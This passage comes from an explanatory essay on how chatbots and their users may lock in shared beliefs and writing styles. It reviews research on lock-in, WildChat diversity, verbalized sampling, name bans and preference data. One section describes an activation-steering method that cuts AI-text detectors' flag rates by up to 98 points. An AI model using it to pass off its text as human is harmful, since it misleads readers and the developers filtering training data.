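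With 100 people and one AI, lock-in occurs if both trust parameters exceed 0.1. The threshold would be far lower for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users if trust did not depend on group size, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' views, its trust in each person is 1/(N − 1). Group size then cancels out, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI's estimate more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that the equations omit some forces, such as fact-checking and knowledge that the AI acquires independently of its users.

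They then replaced the numbers with opinions in a simulation of 100 agents, each run on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held views on four questions from a Reddit debate forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", which ran on the same model and had been given the group's views. On all four questions the agents converged near one end of the scale. In the run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents' views started in two opposing camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

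The instructions account for at least some of this convergence. The agents were told that the authority had expertise and that they themselves were keen to update their beliefs, and they had to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words. They never received new evidence. People who can stay undecided, or who read something other than the chatbot's answers, might converge much less.

### WildChat

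Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each message and arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts as leaves and general ones near the top. Two concepts are far apart if they share only a very general branch, and a set of messages is diverse if its concepts tend to be far apart. The main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

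The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both changes were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts. Diversity may also rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

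They also looked at the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions learn from users and reinforce what users already think, the trend in diversity should turn downwards at each switch. On the main measure, it did all three times. For one of the switches, to a GPT-3.5 Turbo version from January 2024, the result was unclear on several other measures. A separate analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for who they were and when they wrote. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but the result was statistically significant on only two.

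Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. If the trend bends on the day of a switch, something about the new version probably mattered, but versions differ in many ways besides having newer human data. For example, people may bring more of one kind of task to a version that is better at it. OpenAI may also never have trained on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues assume only that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

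The analysis provides no direct evidence about style, because the extraction step reduced every message to short concepts in English, whatever its original language, and discarded the wording. Two users who asked about the same topics in different prose would have looked identical in the data.

### From beliefs to style

The belief equations apply to questions with a right answer, such as what the temperature is. Each new measurement carries information about that answer, and if trust is low enough, this information corrects false beliefs. Style is different because there is no true rate at which people ought to write "underscore". The nearest equivalent of a measurement is reading how other people write, and their writing may already have changed. If everyone starts to use "underscore", the belief that it is an ordinary word becomes true. Style therefore has less to pull it back than belief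 does, although older text and people with little exposure to AI writing still provide some correction.

The threshold doesn't apply to style either. It compares how fast two kinds of certainty grow, and a taste for tidy paragraphs is not an estimate that becomes more certain with each measurement. "Settling on a false value" also can't define lock-in for style, because a good style can lock in as easily as a bad one.

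Double counting does apply to writing style. A developer who finds that raters prefer the model's style may take this as independent evidence that the style is good. But if the raters acquired that preference from earlier versions of the model, the developer is partly counting the model's own influence as evidence that the style is good. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about preference data in general, which developers treat as a source of truth unaffected by the model.

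Some beliefs about style can also be factually wrong. A rater may think that an AI-typical paragraph is easier to understand, and a comprehension test could show otherwise. An editor may believe that most people wrote this way before ChatGPT, and text from that period can show whether they did. The argument about false beliefs applies to claims like these, but not to pure matters of taste.

### What the formal models leave out

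None of these equations allows for people avoiding AI style, though some writers now avoid the best-known AI-typical words. Conformity in the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues can't go below zero, preferences in those of Wei and colleagues only drift towards the model, and the belief equations don't include people who distrust the AI enough to move the other way. The negative k in the illustration is a crude way to include avoidance, but a realistic version would need separate rates for features people notice and features they don't. Thejaswi and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out most other influences on writing, including co-workers, reviewers and the wider media.

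Real users also choose among competing models that learn from one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's text. When a single model trains only on its own output, adding more text that its users selected brings it closer to what they want. With two models, the same step can help less or backfire, because it also changes the other model, whose text then feeds back into the first. A company's model could therefore pick up a rival's habits even if the company responded perfectly to its own raters.

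These formal models also have a fixed population of writers, whereas real languages gain new speakers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) draws on the theory that languages get their structure from being learned and passed on. A child who grows up reading AI prose has no earlier taste to change, so the average preference can shift even if no adult's does. If 2 per cent of the population is replaced each year and newcomers fully adopt the model's style, the effect is the same as a k of 0.02. With s at 0.25 a year, about 7 per cent of the original quirk would survive. The real effect should be smaller, since newcomers also learn from parents, teachers and old books.

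Developers can also change a style on purpose, as OpenAI did with em dashes and goblins. In the illustration, the effect depends on how people's taste has changed in the meantime. Suppose k and s are both 0.25, and model and people have settled at 55 per cent. If the developer resets the model to 30 per cent and then goes back to following people's preferences, the two meet again at 42.5 per cent. The reset undoes only half of the change because raters have grown used to the style and still prefer some of it.

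## Ways to weaken the loop

Developers, institutions and writers can all weaken the loop, but some methods take far more effort than others. A user can reword a request with almost no effort, while some changes to training require a developer to build a new model from scratch. Most of the evidence is about the models, and much less is about the raters, even though lock-in depends on them.

### Asking for several answers

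Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, also proposed a workaround called verbalized sampling. The user asks a model for several answers with the probability of each, then picks one. With their ready-made prompt, the user asks for five answers and can limit them to unlikely ones, with probabilities below 0.10.

A post-trained model asked for one joke about coffee tends to return its most typical joke. Asking for five jokes with their probabilities recovers some of the base model's variety, because the most typical reply to that request is a plausible spread of jokes. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state, the models kept naming California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the states, they were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining dataset.

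Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. The base model of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 45 per cent for diversity in poems. After preference training, the model scored 11 per cent with direct requests and about 30 per cent with verbalized sampling. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and more elaborate versions avoided it in those models.

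It is less clear that asking for probabilities helps. Human readers rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o and a small Llama model, verbalized sampling did about as well as or worse than a plain request for many answers.

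*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and also found that a plain list often did better. In the paper's own method, the model names the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting, and lists options for each. A random-number generator then picks one option at a time, and each pick affects the next list. With Opus 4.8, about 55 answers produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists, counting only answers of near-normal quality. When Opus made the random choices itself, it favoured options near the middle of its lists, and variety in chat answers fell by half. The method needs several extra steps for every answer.

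All these techniques mainly vary what a model writes about. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model prompted directly with the opening "Without a goodbye" wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, the stories are about an email from a friend, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses. But two of these still use a "not X but Y" contrast, a well-known habit of AI style. The DJ's music ends with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence", and the story about the star uses a similar contrast when the star goes out.

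### Changing the model

Anand and colleagues tried to remove the style itself from finished models:

1. They gave a base model and its post-trained version the same 25 openings and recorded the models' internal activity, the numbers each layer computes as the model writes.
2. They subtracted the base model's average activity from the post-trained model's, which gave a direction, v, for each layer.
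3. They tried removing each layer's direction while the post-trained model wrote, and kept the one that most reduced detection by Pangram.

The removal follows a simple formula:

new activity = x − α × (v · x) × v

Here x is the original activity, v has length one, v · x measures how far x points along v, and α sets the strength of the removal.

In a test on 500 new openings per model, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of the 11 models, but by only about six points for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Other detectors also flagged fewer texts from most models. Removing random directions barely changed Pangram's results.

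The altered texts were somewhat worse. A model judge scored them about three quarters of a point below the unaltered ones for both fluency and relevance. Text from base models scored much lower, at 1.7 points below the unaltered texts for fluency and 2.8 for relevance. A small human evaluation found a loss of fluency but none of relevance. These averages include Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, where the method hardly reduced detection, so they may understate the loss in models where it worked.

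The tests covered only English and open models, and the method requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. The method could also make it harder for developers to recognise AI text and keep it out of later training sets.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues tried to keep post-training from reducing the variety of a model's writing. They used a model to tag each chunk of pretraining text with its topic, location, characters and similar features, and trained new models to write the tags before the text. The post-training examples also had tags, but post-training adjusted only how the model answered for given tags and barely changed which tags it chose. The finished model therefore picks a subject, such as a story set in Baghdad, from the wide range it learned in pretraining, and answers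 in the manner it learned in post-training.

Springer and colleagues' largest model had only 2.5 billion parameters. Its stories scored 8.30 for variety, compared with 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.56 for the base model, so the tags closed about 85 per cent of the gap. At every size, average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of the ordinary models' scores. But the post-training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning, so the variety might not survive preference training. The tags also describe content, not wording. Tags for register, such as "chatty", would be an obvious extension, but they were not tested. The method is expensive because it needs tagged pretraining text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used an ordinary base model instead.

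Developers also need a target for variety, because more isn't always better. Skobelev and colleagues measure how often two answers from a model match and divide that by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On three opinion surveys, three of four small models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more human answers, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a model away from that level. One model's ratio started near it and rose to 2.2 on an American survey before recovering. On programming tasks, two models started too varied and two too uniform, and all four moved closer to the human level.

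These experiments measured variety in survey answers and program structure, not in prose. The source of the data also matters, because fine-tuning moves a model towards whatever variety its examples contain. If people wrote those examples with the same chatbot, the model would learn that narrower range as if it were normal human variety.

### Changing the raters and the data

Changing preference data would act more directly on lock-in, but the case for doing so rests mostly on inference. Different raters would produce different data. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, for example, trained writers liked ordinary AI prose much less than general readers did.

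However, a more varied group of raters doesn't guarantee a more varied model, because a single reward model combines their choices into one score. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose an ornate version over a plain one 70 per cent of the time, and the other 40 per cent choose it 30 per cent of the time. Together they choose it 54 per cent of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, preference training would turn an even split in the model's output into 83 per cent ornate. If the two groups were equal in size, the split would stay even. Recruitment can therefore have a large effect, but keeping both tastes with an uneven group would require separate or personalised reward models.

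A company could record raters' exposure to AI at little cost by asking how often they read and use AI text. If it stored the answers with the date, an anonymous identifier for each rater and the two texts they compared, it could check whether the same people's choices change over the years. People remember their exposure imperfectly, though. Giving less weight to heavy users' choices would also mean discounting the preferences of the company's most loyal customers.

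Developers could also drop or reweight pairs in existing preference data until a construction such as "not X but Y" is equally common in preferred and rejected answers. This works only for features that developers think to count, and it would also remove or downweight some pairs in which raters had good reason to prefer the construction. It would not change the fine-tuning examples, which are another likely source of the habit.

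### Text from before ChatGPT

Text from before ChatGPT can serve as a check that later raters can't influence. For each word in a passage, Anand and colleagues found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in public text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. Human continuations had the longest matches in all five genres, followed by those from base models and then post-trained models. The measure is useful for comparison but would be a poor training goal, since a model could score well by copying stock phrases.

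If developers rewarded models for matching text written up to 2022, they would hold back ordinary language change along with AI's influence. New slang would count as an error, and so would new habits among groups who wrote little of the old web. Using the old text only to measure change would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't separate AI's influence from ordinary change. If 30 per cent of articles used a word in 2022 and 45 per cent used it in 2032, the comparison would show a rise of 15 points, but not how much of it would have happened without chatbots.

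Newer human text may carry AI influence, so mixing some older text into each training set is a reasonable compromise. This helps counter drift without making the language of 2022 the only standard. The older text has to be stored separately and dated, because nobody could reliably identify it later.

### Why word bans fall short

The name Elara is common enough in AI fiction to make a good test of bans. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They measured repetition as the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

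repetition = Σ c × (c − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of named characters. The table splits this chance between names that each model already overused and all other names. The last column gives the share of names in the English stories that appear in a US register of real first names.

| Method | Already overused names | Other names | Total | Real names |
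|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Choosing from several sets, with a running count | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban removed more than three quarters of the repetition, but other names began to recur, such as "Hemlock" in stories by Google's Gemma. Many of the replacements were invented. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before the ban, but with the ban in place it called 78 of them "Zorvath". A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help at all.

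In the method in the last row, the model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. This use of verbalized sampling cut repetition by 89 per cent on its own. Keeping a running count of names and ruling out any that had become too common raised the reduction to 95 per cent. The full method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

The wider style hardly changed. The variety of two-word phrases in the stories stayed almost the same under every method. Instructions to avoid clichés left repeated story openings about as common as before, and in one case the most common opening's share rose from 32.5 to 53.8 per cent. Mozo Quesada and colleagues expect that banning a word such as "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more common, but they have not tested this. Replacing a word can also be harder than replacing a name, because the sentence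 may need rewriting.

Removing the source of a habit may work better than banning its results. One open model wrote many stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced the habit to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. A developer could filter out such examples, as OpenAI did with examples that mentioned goblins, and retrain the model to see whether the habit disappears.

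### What writers and institutions can do

Writers can limit how much of a model's wording enters their text by asking it for comments and making the changes themselves. This should preserve more of their own style than accepting a rewrite. Asking only for grammar corrections offers less protection, because models given that instruction also changed the arguments in students' essays. Revising by hand is hardest for people writing in a second language.

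Journals, schools and employers can reduce the rewards for matching a model's style. An editor could accept clear but unusual English, and a teacher could give no marks for polish. Punishing prose that sounds like AI is riskier, since it leads to false accusations and encourages writers to disguise AI text.

### Whose taste should count

One argument against intervening is that it would override people's preferences. General readers slightly preferred ordinary AI prose in blind comparisons, and many writers preferred an AI version of their own paragraph. A developer who trained a model to satisfy creative writing graduates, or to match the web of 2022, would put one group's taste above that of most users. Shared conventions also save readers effort and help authors who would otherwise be at a disadvantage because of their English.

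A company already decides which raters to recruit, what instructions to give them and how strongly to amplify their choices, so leaving the process unchanged isn't neutral. Raters also judge one answer at a time, so each may reasonably prefer the polished version even if all of them would dislike a world in which every letter sounded the same.

How much AI writing should vary depends on the task. Instructions for taking a medicine should read much the same every time, while answers in a simulated survey should vary as much as those of the people it represents. Fiction and personal letters lose much of their purpose when they all sound alike. Developers could therefore keep a plain, consistent style for factual answers and encourage variety elsewhere.

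Some measures don't require agreement about taste. Storing dated text and recording raters' exposure to AI writing would be worthwhile even if the loop turned out to be weak, because neither can be done properly later. Retraining a model towards a chosen style is harder to justify, since someone first has to decide whose style it should be.
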